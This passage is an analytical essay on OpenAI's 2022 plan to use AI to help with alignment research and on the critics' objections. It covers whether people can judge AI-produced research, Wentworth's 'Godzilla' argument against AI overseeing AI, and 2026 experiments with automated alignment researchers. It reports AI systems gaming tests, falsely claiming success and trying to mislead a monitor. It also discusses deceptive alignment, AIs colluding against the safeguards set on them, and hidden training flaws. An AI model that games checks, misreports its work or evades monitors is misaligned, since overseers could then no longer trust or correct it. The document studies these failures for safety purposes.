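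Bensinger wrote of MIRI's plan for solving alignment, "we don't currently have one". MIRI had committed fully to its own research directions from 2017 to 2020, then concluded that they were progressing too slowly to offer significant hope. It now tried to make sure that any idea with "even a tiny scrap of hope" had funding, at MIRI or elsewhere. Bensinger expected MIRI to put everything it had into any idea that came to offer significant hope, but none had yet. He thought a plan was crucial for organizations trying to build AGI, and MIRI was not one of them. A reader replied that MIRI's intentions still mattered, because it wanted someone to build a friendly AI eventually and might want to do so itself.

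### "Just a meta-plan"

One commenter spent about two hours on a numbered list of objections and concluded, "The plan is not a plan at all! It's just a meta-plan." OpenAI had described how it would look for a solution, but not what the solution might be. In the commenter's paraphrase, OpenAI didn't know how to solve alignment, so it wanted to build an AI that would make people smarter and then try again.

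The commenter's best example was robustness and interpretability, which OpenAI had called important, though it was hard to see where the plan used them. The commenter compared this to a theorem that assumes X but whose proof never relies on X. In that case, either the theorem doesn't need the assumption or the proof has a gap.

The commenter wanted OpenAI to state its assumptions, publish predictions that could prove them wrong, and set up a procedure for checking them and changing course. The list showed how much the plan took for granted:

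- OpenAI relied on trial and error, which is safe only if the method is very unlikely to fail or if clear warnings come before a catastrophe.
- OpenAI had no stated test for whether a useful assistant would already be too dangerous, so it could keep building stronger models in the hope that the next one would be able to help.
- While the alignment team used one model for research, other employees would be building the next. OpenAI had to be able to delay that work, or else assume that the current model would not kill everyone before the research was finished. The commenter saw no procedure for a delay.
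- OpenAI did not say what it would do with an aligned AGI. If it simply sold access, nothing in the plan explained how that would stop another developer from building a misaligned one.

The commenter also deleted one item at random, to discourage anyone from treating the list as complete.

The commenter also thought the plan would be irresponsible if it belonged to the whole company, because work on research assistants could also advance capabilities and leave the world worse off if the plan failed. It made more sense if it belonged to an alignment team that had no power over the rest of OpenAI and was trying to make the best use of research that would happen anyway. The commenter assumed the second was true and found it "very sad".

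Someone else defended the team on similar grounds, arguing that it might have no better option if the alternative to using language models for alignment research was falling behind when other people automated machine learning. The list's author agreed that people should use the assistants in that situation, but thought it would be better to do nothing if making them useful required advances that would also help capabilities research and that OpenAI could not keep to itself. The author also conceded that one of the list's claims about capabilities was false as written.

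The list only partly answered Yudkowsky's question about how much the field depended on MIRI. The commenter claimed three points as original, attributed three almost entirely to MIRI, and was unsure about the rest. Someone who had read most of MIRI's public work could find many of its objections without further help, but that is little evidence of whether people who had never read it would have found them.

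### Other readers' objections

John Wentworth linked to three essays he had already written, one for each of the main ideas he rejected: relying on iteration and human feedback, breaking problems into parts for debate, and using AI to help align AI. Another commenter argued that training can select for intelligence but, beyond some level of capability, not for good values, because developers select models by their behavior and a deceptively aligned model would pass. In symbols, the commenter claimed that

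$$P(\text{behaves well} \mid \text{aligned}) \approx P(\text{behaves well} \mid \text{misaligned})$$

for sufficiently intelligent models. If this is right, good behavior is no evidence of alignment. Suppose 10% of the models that a training process could produce are aligned, and every model passes the behavioral tests. The chance that a model which passes is aligned is still 10%. If developers could also examine the models' internal workings and catch half of the misaligned ones without rejecting any aligned ones, the chance would rise to $0.10/(0.10+0.45)$, or about 18%. This is one reason why interpretability mattered to the plan, and why OpenAI needed to say where it came in.

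A reader who had talked to researchers working on language models thought OpenAI was making a different bet, that a model might become as useful as a graduate student while remaining about as deceptive as GPT-3, which the reader thought was not deceptive at all. The equation above would not yet apply to such a model, and developers could use the model before the danger appeared.

One objection has not held up well. A reader wrote that using language models to advance alignment research was "not going to work" because they were bad at mathematics, long chains of reasoning and sticking to one idea. The reader thought they might inspire a researcher, but only in the way a walk or a shower might. By the beginning of 2026, Claude was doing much more than that at Anthropic, including writing code and running experiments.

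The most thorough review was *My thoughts on OpenAI's alignment plan*, posted on 30 December 2022 after about a week of work. It divided the plan into six steps. The author did not expect the plan to prevent an existential catastrophe if any step failed, and the first five had to succeed before someone else built a misaligned AGI.

| Step | The author's rating of how well OpenAI and Leike had covered it |
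|---|---|
| Build an AI assistant that can help with alignment research | Adequate |
| Use it mainly for alignment, and slow capabilities research when necessary | Inadequate |
| Evaluate the alignment strategies it proposes | Unclear |
| Decide when it is safe to build a more powerful assistant | Unaddressed |
| Use AI to end the period of acute risk | Unaddressed |
| Work out what future humanity wants, and use AI to achieve it | Unaddressed |

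The author supported the first step and Leike's modest goal of aligning a useful assistant. The author also agreed with Leike that the burden of proof lay with developers, but OpenAI had not said how it would decide that a new system was aligned enough. The author imagined a well-meaning researcher whose current model doubles the speed of alignment research. A slightly larger model might make the research ten times as fast. The researcher goes ahead with it because every model so far has been safe and the AI assistants see no major problem, but the new model turns out to be catastrophic.

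Whether one model can help align the next depends largely on how much smarter the next one is. The author suggested that an AI with an IQ of 100 might find a way to align one with an IQ of 102, but not one with an IQ of 200. If the next jump is as large as the second, the current model's research may not help. The author had no strong view about which size of jump was more likely, but wanted OpenAI to say how it would find out and what it would do if it remained unsure.

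Readers responded well to the review. One praised its detail and constructive tone, but questioned its suggestion that AI might be especially good at finding new ways to think about alignment. The reader had seen language models help someone explore more creative directions, but thought this would be hard to scale and that people would struggle to evaluate the results.

A reader who answered the challenge in January 2023 was less sympathetic and judged the plan by a management checklist for goals, which should be specific, measurable, achievable, relevant and time-bound. The reader objected that OpenAI had not defined its goals precisely or explained how to measure them. Nor had it said when it would move from human feedback to automated research, or how much of its resources alignment would get. The reader also weakly suspected that OpenAI was using alignment research to look responsible,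 as a polluter might use green advertising.

Commenters challenged the reader's claims about OpenAI's motives. One wrote that a vague plan might be a cover, but it might also be unfinished work the team had decided to share early. Others questioned two supporting claims, that alignment had always meant preventing AI from killing everyone and that ChatGPT's launch had not gone as OpenAI expected. The reader backed down on the first and accepted that the evidence for the second was weak. The complaints about timing and measurement did not depend on either claim.

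### Leike's response, and what critics could fairly ask for

Leike thanked the people who had responded to the challenge and wrote that he would be "very excited to see more critiques of our approach". He linked to his essay of 5 December, which he thought would give them more to criticize, though he did not expect it to persuade most of them. Many critics were just as polite. The critic who wrote the numbered list strongly endorsed publishing the plan, and *Thoughts on the OpenAI alignment plan* opened by thanking Leike's team, on the grounds that open discussion helps people find flaws in their own plans.

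No organization could have given the critics everything they wanted. OpenAI could not list the discoveries it hoped AI systems would make, and there was no accepted way to measure whether an AI had good values. MIRI had worked on alignment for years and had no plan of its own to offer. The January checklist granted that no other organization met its standard either, but argued that this would not make a misaligned AI any less deadly.

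OpenAI could have met other requests without solving alignment. It could have said who would decide whether to train a stronger model, what evidence would make them wait, and whether the alignment team could stop them. Drug developers don't know whether a new drug works, but they can decide in advance which results would end the trial. It was fair to ask the same of OpenAI, and fairer than asking it of MIRI, because OpenAI was building the systems. When OpenAI announced Superalignment seven months later, it still did not say what result would make it delay a more capable model.

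## Would people notice if the AI's research was wrong?

OpenAI's plan works only if people can tell the AI's good research from the bad. If they can't, running more copies of the AI only adds mistakes faster. Jan Leike thought reviewers could tell the difference, because he considered judging research easier than doing it. John Wentworth thought that people who couldn't do the research themselves would usually judge it badly and not realize it.

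### Leike's case

Anyone can check a completed sudoku in a few minutes, even one that took an expert an hour to fill in. Leike's first example in *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach* is the general version of this. A problem is in NP if a computer can quickly check a proposed solution, and in P if a computer can also find one quickly. Most computer scientists believe that some NP problems are not in P, though nobody has proved it. If they are right, checking is easier than solving for a large class of problems.

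Leike also gave everyday examples of things that are easier to judge than to do. Football spectators can tell who is winning, though few could play at that level. A shopper can compare two smartphones without being able to build either. Employers spend far less time assessing their staff than the staff spend working, but if those assessments were uninformative, promotions and firings would be close to random.

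He also gave cases where the pattern fails. Buyers of nutritional supplements would need a laboratory to check what is in the bottle, and the market is full of products that don't contain what they should. It's easier to write your own signature than to tell whether a signature is a forgery of yours. A computer can encrypt a picture of a dog instantly, but someone who sees only the encrypted file will struggle to tell whether it contains a dog.

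Of Leike's examples, academic research is the closest to the alignment research he wanted to automate, and he admitted that people find it very hard to evaluate. NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, has tested its reviewing by giving the same papers to two committees. Leike estimated that a paper takes more than 1,000 hours to write and about 12 to review. The committees still agreed on 77% of decisions to accept or reject, and on 94% of decisions to accept the papers with the highest ratings. He called this an incredibly high rate, at least as good as the 70% to 80% agreement between OpenAI's own raters on much simpler tasks.

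*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites the same experiments as evidence that peer review is a weak measure of quality, because a second committee would have rejected about half of the papers that the first accepted. Both descriptions can be true. Suppose two committees each accept 24 papers out of 100, with 12 in common. Both reject 64, so they agree on 76 papers, even though each rejects half of the papers the other accepts. Committees that picked 24 papers at random would agree about 64% of the time. Reviewers do better than chance, but much of their agreement is about what to reject. OpenAI's plan depends more on what they accept, since those results would shape the next model.

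Leike also argued that if alignment research is no easier to judge than to produce, human researchers have the same problem. A person who solved alignment would be unable to convince anyone else that the solution worked, and every company building AGI would have to find its own. A commenter on Wentworth's essay similarly argued that if people can't recognize a good idea when they see one, a plan for people to solve alignment by themselves is doomed too.

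This is a good reply to anyone who distrusts AI research but would accept the same paper from a human, though it doesn't show that the two are equally easy to judge. Reviewers know from long experience how people make mistakes, and a human author hasn't been trained over thousands of rounds to win their approval. Leike himself made an exception for work designed to mislead. Go programs that beat every human have simple weaknesses that an opponent can exploit. A malicious AI could plant a hidden flaw in a model by controlling the random numbers used in its training, and a reviewer who didn't know this trick would find nothing wrong with the training code.

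Leike also left open how much of the advantage depends on being able to try things out. Programmers normally check code by running it. If they fear that an AI has hidden something dangerous in the code, they have to read it first, and Leike thought it might then be easier to rewrite the program than to find the flaw. He mentioned Rice's theorem, which implies that no general procedure can determine from a program's text what it will do.

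### Progress that researchers can measure

Leike argued for iteration partly by complaining that theoretical alignment researchers have little to go on except whether other researchers think they are making progress, and those researchers mostly disagree. He compared working with even a rough measure of progress to training a neural network, which requires knowing only which small adjustment will improve the score, not the final answer.

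His team could test assisted evaluation by deliberately making a model's answer slightly better or worse, then measuring how accurately and quickly people noticed the difference with various kinds of AI help. He planned to train AI research assistants on which outputs alignment researchers preferred, much as OpenAI had trained InstructGPT on its contractors' preferences.

Leike knew that a model can learn to raise any score without doing what the score is supposed to measure. He expected to use each measure until it stopped being informative, then replace it. Deliberately changing answers provides a fairly good measure because the experimenter knows which version is worse. Researchers' preferences are weaker evidence because a model can score well by repeating a mistaken idea that alignment researchers share, and nothing in the score would show that it needs replacing.

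### The client who doesn't know what to ask for

Three months after Leike's essay, *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* (Wentworth, 2023) compared the future users of an automated researcher to the client in a comedy sketch. The client wants an expert to draw seven red lines, all perpendicular to each other, some in green ink and some in transparent ink. The expert can't do it and can't get her to understand why.

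Wentworth thought something similar happens by default when people hand over mental work they couldn't do themselves. The expert might deliver something that looks right and hide its faults. Both sides might wrongly believe they understand each other. A well-meaning expert might ignore the client's confused instructions and guess wrong about what the client wants. He thought the users' ignorance was the main obstacle, whereas most schemes for automating alignment try to make the AI a better expert.

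Wentworth gave an example involving a language model that only predicts text. The model has proposed an action, and a user asks it whether people will be happy with the results. It writes whatever would be likely to follow that question on the internet. A researcher examines the model with interpretability tools and correctly reports that it isn't trying to deceive anyone. The researcher's boss then decides to trust the answer, even though it contains no information about what the action will do. Wentworth expected at least 30% of the people who hope to outsource alignment to notice this particular mistake, but he expected mistakes in practice to be subtler.

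It takes some expertise to tell an expert from a confident fool, so choosing a better expert doesn't solve the problem. Wentworth quoted the programmer and essayist Paul Graham, who argued that a company whose managers have no taste can't fix its ugly products by hiring a great designer, because the managers won't recognize one. Training a model with human feedback has the same problem, because raters who can't distinguish expert writing about alignment from a good imitation will reward both.

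Iteration, which Leike was confident in, doesn't solve this problem either. Iterative design means building something, seeing what goes wrong and fixing it, and a client can't fix a problem they don't notice. Wentworth had already made this argument in "Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails", which he named as his answer to the first pillar of OpenAI's plan, training on human feedback.

He thought better interfaces could prevent some mistakes. He retold a story in which pilots kept retracting the landing gear by accident because its lever looked just like the flap lever beside it. The mistakes stopped after someone attached a small rubber wheel to the landing gear lever. But whoever designs an interface has to know which mistakes to prevent, so designing one also takes expertise. His main advice was that anyone hoping to delegate alignment research should learn to do it themselves, especially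 the parts that concern systems smarter than people. Their understanding would probably remain limited, but he expected even partial improvements to help.

### Does this prove too much?

In the most popular comment under Wentworth's post, Jonathan Paulson objected that people outsource mental work all the time, and that most office jobs consist of such work. He argued that people can do this because it's often easier to be confident that work is correct than to do it.

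Wentworth answered that most successful outsourcing falls into one of three groups. In the first, the customer could have done the work, as when a software manager who used to be a programmer assigns a task. In the second, the work only has to look good to people who don't understand it. In the third, the customer is buying something standardized, such as a simple will, and other experts keep the quality up. For instance, patients are easily fooled by placebos, but other doctors have some idea of which treatments work.

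Paulson replied that Tim Cook couldn't design an iPhone and that Boeing's chief executive couldn't design an airliner. He also thought the comparison with an ignorant client was unfair, because the people reading the AI's ideas would be AI researchers and engineers, who already make use of papers from other laboratories that may be wrong or irrelevant. Wentworth guessed that Steve Jobs could have done almost any single part of the work on the iPhone, and that this was a major reason Apple had not produced anything comparable since. He also expected that Boeing's planes, though they fly, are far from optimal.

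Wentworth's example of failed outsourcing is his uncle, who works in the septic business and paid someone to write an app to keep track of his customers. The app was slow, buggy and hard to use. Another commenter pointed out that the uncle didn't need to know how to code to see this. Wentworth agreed, but said his uncle still couldn't pick out a competent developer in advance or keep paying new ones until one did a good job. The uncle could tell that the app was bad, but that wasn't enough to get him a good one. If the app had been fast and pleasant to use but exposed his customers' data, he might not have noticed the problem.

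One commenter suggested a rule that covers most of these cases. People who don't understand a job can still get it done if they can verify the result, offer a believable reward for it, and find someone able to achieve it. President Kennedy didn't have to understand rocket design to see whether astronauts had landed on the moon. The commenter agreed that alignment has no comparable way to check the result, and concluded, much as Leike had, that without one people couldn't trust their own solutions either.

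Wentworth agreed that this was true at any given moment, but pointed out that as people learn more about alignment, they can check more of the work and so delegate more of it. The commenter then suggested that an AI could propose verification methods for people to check. Wentworth compared this to the client in the sketch hiring someone to check the plan for checking the lines, when she would do better to try drawing a few herself.

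The two sides disagreed less than it first appears. Both thought people needed to study alignment themselves, and Wentworth allowed that an expert could delegate some of the work. One reader who planned to use AI for the research said people should work on alignment now, largely so they would be ready to automate it. The reader thought that if today's researchers could succeed given much more time, they would have a reasonable chance with the help of many roughly human-level AI systems. Wentworth and his critics still disagreed about how much someone who couldn't have found a solution can learn by reading one.

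A later review of *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* sided with the critics, with conditions. The reviewer thought Wentworth had not properly addressed the main reason for hope, which is that people can understand ideas they couldn't have invented. If this were mostly false, no one could win an argument by being right, and the reviewer didn't think we live in such a world. An AI could also be trained to explain its ideas clearly to the people judging them, though nobody could easily test whether this training still worked on alignment research.

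But the reviewer defended outsourcing only for a very cautious developer. Such a developer would move one step at a time, think hard about each of the AI's proposals, and have strong protections against deception, which nobody yet knew how to build. A reckless company might ask its AI about alignment, receive reckless suggestions and follow them with more confidence than before. This defense helps Leike's idea more than it helps a company in a race, because racing leaves less time to think.

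### How good a reviewer has to be

Reviewers can be much better than chance and still accept mostly bad research. Suppose an AI produces 10,000 alignment proposals, of which 1% are sound, and a judge accepts 90% of the sound ones. Let $f$ be the fraction of flawed proposals that the judge also accepts. The share of accepted proposals that are sound is

$$P(\text{sound} \mid \text{accepted}) = \frac{0.01 \times 0.9}{0.01 \times 0.9 + 0.99 f}.$$

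The judge accepts 90 of the 100 sound proposals. If $f$ is 5%, the judge also accepts 495 of the 9,900 flawed ones, and only about 15% of the accepted proposals are sound. If $f$ is 0.1%, the judge accepts about 10 flawed proposals, and about 90% of the accepted proposals are sound.

This hypothetical judge is right about 95% of the time in the first case, which would satisfy most reviewers. Evaluating the proposals is also far easier than writing a sound one, since the AI manages that only once in a hundred attempts. Leike could therefore be right that evaluation is generally easier than generation, and the plan could still fail because the evaluation isn't accurate enough. An AI that wrote a larger share of sound proposals would help. If half of them were sound, about 95% of the research accepted would be sound, even with the judge who accepts 5% of the flawed proposals.

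The fraction $f$ can also rise over time. If developers train the AI on the judge's decisions, it will write more of whatever the judge accepts, including the kinds of flawed proposal the judge tends to miss. If $f$ rises to 20%, only about 4% of the accepted proposals are sound.

### Research without feedback from the world

One critic of OpenAI's August 2022 plan compared training an AI on people's opinions of alignment essays to training a Go program without a board, by having people who didn't know the rules rate its moves. The program might learn to make moves that impressed those people, whereas real Go programs became superhuman by playing the game. The critic wanted the training signal to come from whether the AI's methods produced aligned systems.

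Another reader answered that this signal isn't available. Developers can reward a model for appearing to follow people's intentions, but to reward it for actually having the right intentions, they would need to see inside it far better than anyone can. The critic agreed, and called finding a usable signal the challenge of our times. A different reader thought the critic had misplaced the difficulty, which lay in alignment itself. A sufficiently able model might judge alignment essays as well as any person, but neither could safely test whether the ideas work. This argument is close to Leike's point about human research.

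For work that people can't judge directly, OpenAI mainly planned to have AI help them judge it in smaller pieces. Wentworth had rejected this second pillar in his "Rant on Problem Factorization", where he disputes that people can generally solve hard problems by dividing them into parts and working on each part separately. The critic with the Go example had a related worry about insight. He had slowly absorbed a way of thinking from a probability textbook, and doubted that he could have got it from a summary or pointed to the page that contained it. He also imagined a Christian of a thousand years ago asking whether a machine could be in communion with Spirit. However this person divided the question, the smaller questions would probably rest on the same beliefs.

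This is a serious problem for research that requires people to change their assumptions, but much alignment research doesn't. A reviewer can separately check whether an experiment used enough data, whether the code does what the paper describes and whether the cited work exists. Judging whether the experiment was worth doing and what it means is harder to split into separate checks.

Philosophy is the extreme case, and Leike was less optimistic about it. The LessWrong reader who had raised the subject asked him how likely three outcomes were: the AI does good philosophy, it clearly fails, or it seems to succeed but leads people to wrong conclusions. The last was the most worrying, because nobody would know to look for another approach. Even a clear failure could come too late, when AI was already at least as good as people at everything else. The reader suggested training AI simultaneously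 on all the kinds of reasoning that alignment needs, rather than leaving philosophy until last, so that developers would learn early if one kind lagged behind.

How much this matters depends on how many philosophical questions developers have to answer before they can build the next system safely. Leike expected few. He counted many questions about rational decisions as part of making AI capable, and he was willing to leave the question of which beings deserve moral concern until later. The reader's list was longer and included how an AI should improve its own thinking and how it could protect people from bad philosophical ideas. Some of these questions would arise for an ordinary research assistant, but it could probably help debug an experiment before anyone had settled them.

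### Errors that nobody planted

An AI can produce research that misleads people without being deceptive. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute, deliberately leaves aside models that sabotage research. It covers honest errors in what it calls an overall safety assessment, which is an estimate, based on all the available research, of how likely the next model is to be secretly pursuing goals of its own.

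Bowkis and colleagues borrow a distinction from Leike between crisp tasks, which have clear answers, and fuzzy ones, which don't. Checking whether a piece of code runs is crisp. Judging whether a photograph shows a bus is slightly fuzzy, but people are good at it. Judging whether an experiment on a small model is evidence about a much larger one is fuzzy, and people often get it wrong. They think safety assessments depend heavily on judgments like this last one, because developers can't test a dangerous model by letting it do harm.

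Human researchers get such questions wrong too, but Bowkis and colleagues give several reasons why reviewers may find an AI's errors harder to catch. Training on human approval removes the errors that people notice and leaves the others. AI systems also make mistakes that would be strange for a person. For instance, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal to the model that it is being tested. AI systems can also produce far more research than people have time to read, and might eventually rely on arguments that no human can follow.

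Some of the evidence for this comes from tasks where people caught the problem. Bowkis and colleagues report that on impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success in 29% of samples. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes AI systems that seem to barely try on conceptual and writing tasks that are very hard to check. It attributes much of their tendency to merely appear to succeed to how developers grade such work in training. These findings are warnings about what developers are rewarding, but they don't measure how many errors went unnoticed.

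Correct papers can also lead to a wrong conclusion when combined. Suppose people initially think there is a 20% chance that a new model is scheming, and each of ten papers halves the odds. If the papers are independent, the probability falls to about 0.02%. But if they all rely on the same theory of how models behave, and there is a 10% chance that the theory is wrong and the papers are uninformative, the probability is still about 2%, some 80 times higher. Splitting the assessment into smaller questions doesn't fix this, because someone still has to work out how the answers depend on each other. Bowkis and colleagues find that existing methods of scalable oversight don't handle this step well.

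They also explain why science's usual practice of correcting errors over time may fail here. Nineteenth-century physicists wrongly believed that a substance called the aether carried light. Later experiments and theory corrected the mistake, which had put no one in danger. If an overconfident safety assessment leads a company to deploy a misaligned model, the correction may come too late to prevent harm.

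Joe Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, took some comfort that other fields share the difficulty of checking AI's work. Companies that want AI to do science and engineering will have to learn how to do it, and alignment researchers can use their methods. But mistakes in those fields may do less harm, and the better methods may arrive after AI progress has already accelerated.

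### When researchers have a score to improve

*Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment* suggests starting with alignment research that people can check through experiments or formal proofs, then using the results to help automate conceptual alignment research. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tests how well AI agents do the checkable research.

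They built automated researchers from Claude Opus 4.8 and had them reduce ten known faults in small open models. The faults included deception, agreeing with a user's mistaken beliefs, and helping with disguised harmful requests. Five agents worked on each fault in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one GPU, checked the score and tried again. It could see the other agents' results, but it couldn't use answers from a stronger model or any of the test data.

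For each benchmark $b$, the score was the fraction of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

$$\text{closed}(b) = \frac{\text{score}_b - \text{baseline}_b}{1 - \text{baseline}_b}.$$

A model that went from 0.6 to 0.8 had closed half the gap to 1.0. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of this fraction over three to five benchmarks, so a method scored zero overall if even one benchmark did not improve. An evaluator also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

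The agents made progress on all ten faults. For every fault, their highest-scoring method also improved the model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. Methods the researchers selected for further testing still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, and nearly always reduced bad behavior in Petri, an automated audit designed to provoke it in conversation. When agents worked on only one benchmark, their results did not generalize. Much of the success therefore depended on people choosing several good tests for each fault.

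Chen and colleagues also asked 28 researchers with at least a year's experience in AI safety for ideas, and gave them up to eight hours for each. The 30 ideas covered seven of the faults. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favors the agents, because only they could learn from their results. The agents' figure is also the best of roughly 150 scored methods, some of which will have done well by luck. For three of the seven faults, no human idea both passed the ability check and improved on the untrained model, so an agent only had to do both to win. It's probably safer to conclude that the agents can try many ideas cheaply, since they cost about $4 an hour and the researchers earned $150.

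In a smaller experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 designed training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model than Sonnet 5. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the early Opus model scored 65% on an alignment audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. This is close to OpenAI's 2022 plan for one model to help align a stronger one. However, Sonnet 5 was trying to raise the score on this same kind of audit, and the early Opus model had already had some alignment training.

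The agents also cheated occasionally. A second model reviewed the records of 1,601 attempts and found cheating in 39 (2.4%). In 26 cases, an agent had resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to score higher by chance. Other agents imitated the format of the tests or tried to mislead the monitor that approved their plans. None of the methods that Chen and colleagues reported came from these attempts, but the researchers noted that the agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

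All of this supports Leike's view in the case of faults that people can already measure. Reviewers could rely mostly on benchmark scores to judge the 1,601 methods, rather than decide whether each one was a good idea. Chen and colleagues say that their results may not extend to open-ended research, and that agents have nothing to work on when a fault is too new or too rare to have a benchmark.

### When they have only a question

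Kirgis and colleagues gave agents a more open task. They gave an AI agent the main research question from each of two NeurIPS submissions, then asked original authors to review what it wrote. The submissions were unpublished, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect changes in data that make a certain kind of prediction model unreliable.

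The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8. Each had six days, $3,000 to spend on running the model, further credit for experiments, and internet access. They did all the engineering themselves, from debugging rented machines to running hundreds of experiments. The reviewers liked the agents' literature surveys and found that their initial ideas resembled those the human teams had started with.

The finished papers were still clear rejections, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had tested promising ideas on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets, dropped them when the tests failed, and settled on weaker ones. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but stopped after five. The other tried a few ways of detecting the problem from the model's inner workings and, when they failed, concluded that no such method could help. Co-author Viet Nguyen called this a "proof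 by example" fallacy. Both agents had more than half of their $3,000 left at the end.

Kirgis and colleagues repeated the second project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and saw most of the same faults, though this agent spent its budget too fast rather than too slowly. Two papers are still a very small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself rapidly, which could have affected the test's design.

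In this case people did notice that the research was wrong. But the reviewers had spent months on the same questions, so they knew far more than Wentworth's ignorant client. Nobody tested whether a busy engineer without that experience would have seen the faults. Nor did anyone test whether the experts would have caught an error in a clear, thorough and convincing paper, because the agents weren't good enough to write one.

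The agents also had AI reviewers, whose verdicts came fairly close to the human one. The agents' own reviewer never accepted a draft, and its final reports listed many of the faults that the human experts later found. That fits Leike's claim, since the same kind of model could identify problems that it couldn't fix. But the reports mixed serious faults with minor ones, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. An outside reviewing tool recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents gave its opinion too much weight. Because neither paper deserved acceptance, the experiment can't show whether the stricter reviewer would have recognized a good one.

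## Would an AI able to do the research already be dangerous?

OpenAI's plan requires an AI system that is good at alignment research, and such a system might be dangerous before anyone has aligned it. OpenAI conceded this among the limitations it listed in August 2022. Critics argued that an AI too weak to be dangerous would probably be too weak to help much, and that developers would have to align an AI strong enough to solve the problem before it could help them with alignment.

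The dilemma depends on three levels of capability. Let $c_u$ be the level at which an AI becomes useful enough for the plan, $c_d$ the level at which a misaligned AI could do catastrophic harm, and $c_a$ the highest level at which developers can align an AI with the methods they already have. The loop can start if

$$c_u < c_d \quad \text{or} \quad c_u \le c_a.$$

If $c_u$ is below $c_d$, developers can use an imperfectly aligned AI, as long as they can get good work out of it. If $c_u$ is no higher than $c_a$, the AI may be powerful enough to cause a catastrophe, but developers can align it without its help.

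One person who answered Rob Bensinger's challenge doubted that OpenAI would get past this point. People are general intelligences and haven't solved alignment, so the respondent didn't expect a system short of general intelligence to help enough. The exception was that human researchers might lack only some specific ability, such as proving very hard theorems, which a tool could supply without being a general intelligence. The respondent expected them to need more, in which case they would have to "solve the alignment problem in order to solve the alignment problem". Another respondent thought that an AI able to write out valuable new ideas about alignment would already be close to human level. AlphaTensor, DeepMind's system for finding faster ways to multiply matrices, had made mathematical discoveries, but people still had to write the paper.

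Bensinger referred readers to "AGI Ruin", Yudkowsky's long June 2022 list of reasons to expect catastrophe. Yudkowsky expected many of the worst alignment problems to appear only in systems that were already dangerous. Methods tested on safe systems would then have to work on dangerous ones at the first attempt. If he was right, developers can't safely find $c_a$ by experiment, because they would learn they had passed it only when something went wrong. He also doubted that people could keep very intelligent AIs in check by setting them against each other, since the AIs might cooperate instead.

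### Asking Godzilla for help

Wentworth made a similar argument the same month in *Godzilla Strategies* (Wentworth, 2022), which he later gave as his answer to OpenAI's idea of using AI to help align AI. The title comes from a comic essay by the computer scientist James Mickens, which Wentworth quotes at the start. Mickens describes a proposal to have software detect and repeat the calculations that unreliable hardware gets wrong. He objects that software barely works even on good hardware, and compares the proposal to asking Godzilla, the film monster that tramples Tokyo, to protect the city from Mega-Godzilla.

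Wentworth thought people made the same mistake when they proposed using one AI to oversee another, having two AIs debate, or using a partly aligned AI to help design its successor. He asked readers to imagine being the mayor of Tokyo, whose researchers describe an elaborate set of safeguards. The mayor can't think of anything they have missed, but Wentworth thought she should still say no, because something unexpected will go wrong and the plan leaves no way to recover.

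He reasoned that people ask an AI to oversee another AI because they can't see the problems themselves, so nobody is left to catch what the overseer misses. He thought people depend in a similar way on an AI that helps to build its successor, because if they had a better method for detecting misalignment in the successor, they would already have used it on the AI that helped build it. But OpenAI planned to have people review the research, so the strength of this argument depends on how well they can review it.

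Many commenters objected to the example from computing. One worked for a company whose storage products sell very well and use several layers of error detection to recover from hardware failures. Computer memory can correct a single wrong bit and detect two, using 8 extra bits for every 64 bits of data. Wentworth replied that engineers can do this because Claude Shannon and Richard Hamming gave them a precise theory of errors. He said he would be much more optimistic about having one AI oversee another if there were an equally good theory of alignment.

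The first commenter answered that imperfect safeguards can be effective in combination. One might look for parts of a neural network that work out how to poison people, another for unusual use of computing power, and another for parts that the other safeguards can't interpret. If each safeguard has only a 5% chance of catching a dangerous AI and they work independently, the chance that it gets past 100 of them is $0.95^{100}$, or about 0.6%. But the safeguards may not be independent. Another commenter pointed out that safety engineering relies on failures being mostly random and unrelated, while an AI looking for a way through may find one that defeats many safeguards at once. Wentworth added that with interpretability tools good enough to make the safeguards work, developers could probably do without the second AI.

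A different commenter defended competition, arguing that customers do better when several companies want their business than when one has a monopoly, and that small countries get better treatment when several great powers want their support. Developers could also divide the computing power meant for one AI between two different ones and reward whichever was more helpful, so the plan would not have to add a second monster. Wentworth answered that people fighting alongside Godzilla are too weak for their support to matter. He thought AIs at or somewhat above human level could soon become just as indifferent to human support, because people can copy them so easily. The argument for competition also requires people to know which AI has helped them more.

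In the comment closest to OpenAI's actual plan, an ordinary Tokyo policeman trains a slightly stronger policeman who still does what the first one wants. The second trains a stronger one, and so on. At some point a policeman might report that the next one would be a Godzilla and that he doesn't know how to prevent it. Wentworth replied that a chain of 100 creatures between the policeman and Godzilla only adds 100 places for something to go wrong. The commenter suggested using several interlinked chains, so that one bad link wouldn't matter.

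The policeman is a better comparison for Leike's proposal, because Leike wanted to start with an AI that wasn't dangerous. In his Godzilla analogy, Wentworth assumes that the AI doing the research is already dangerous, which is the point he and Leike disagreed about. His argument is much stronger for the later steps of the loop, when the AI doing the checking could be dangerous. The policeman's warning would help at that stage only if OpenAI was prepared to stop when it came.

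Other readers asked whether it wouldn't be better to have Godzilla on their side than to face Mega-Godzilla alone. Wentworth had anticipated this and asked people not to post the same comment twenty times. The question is reasonable for a team that expects other people to build dangerous AI anyway, but OpenAI was deciding whether to build it and, like the mayor, could still refuse.

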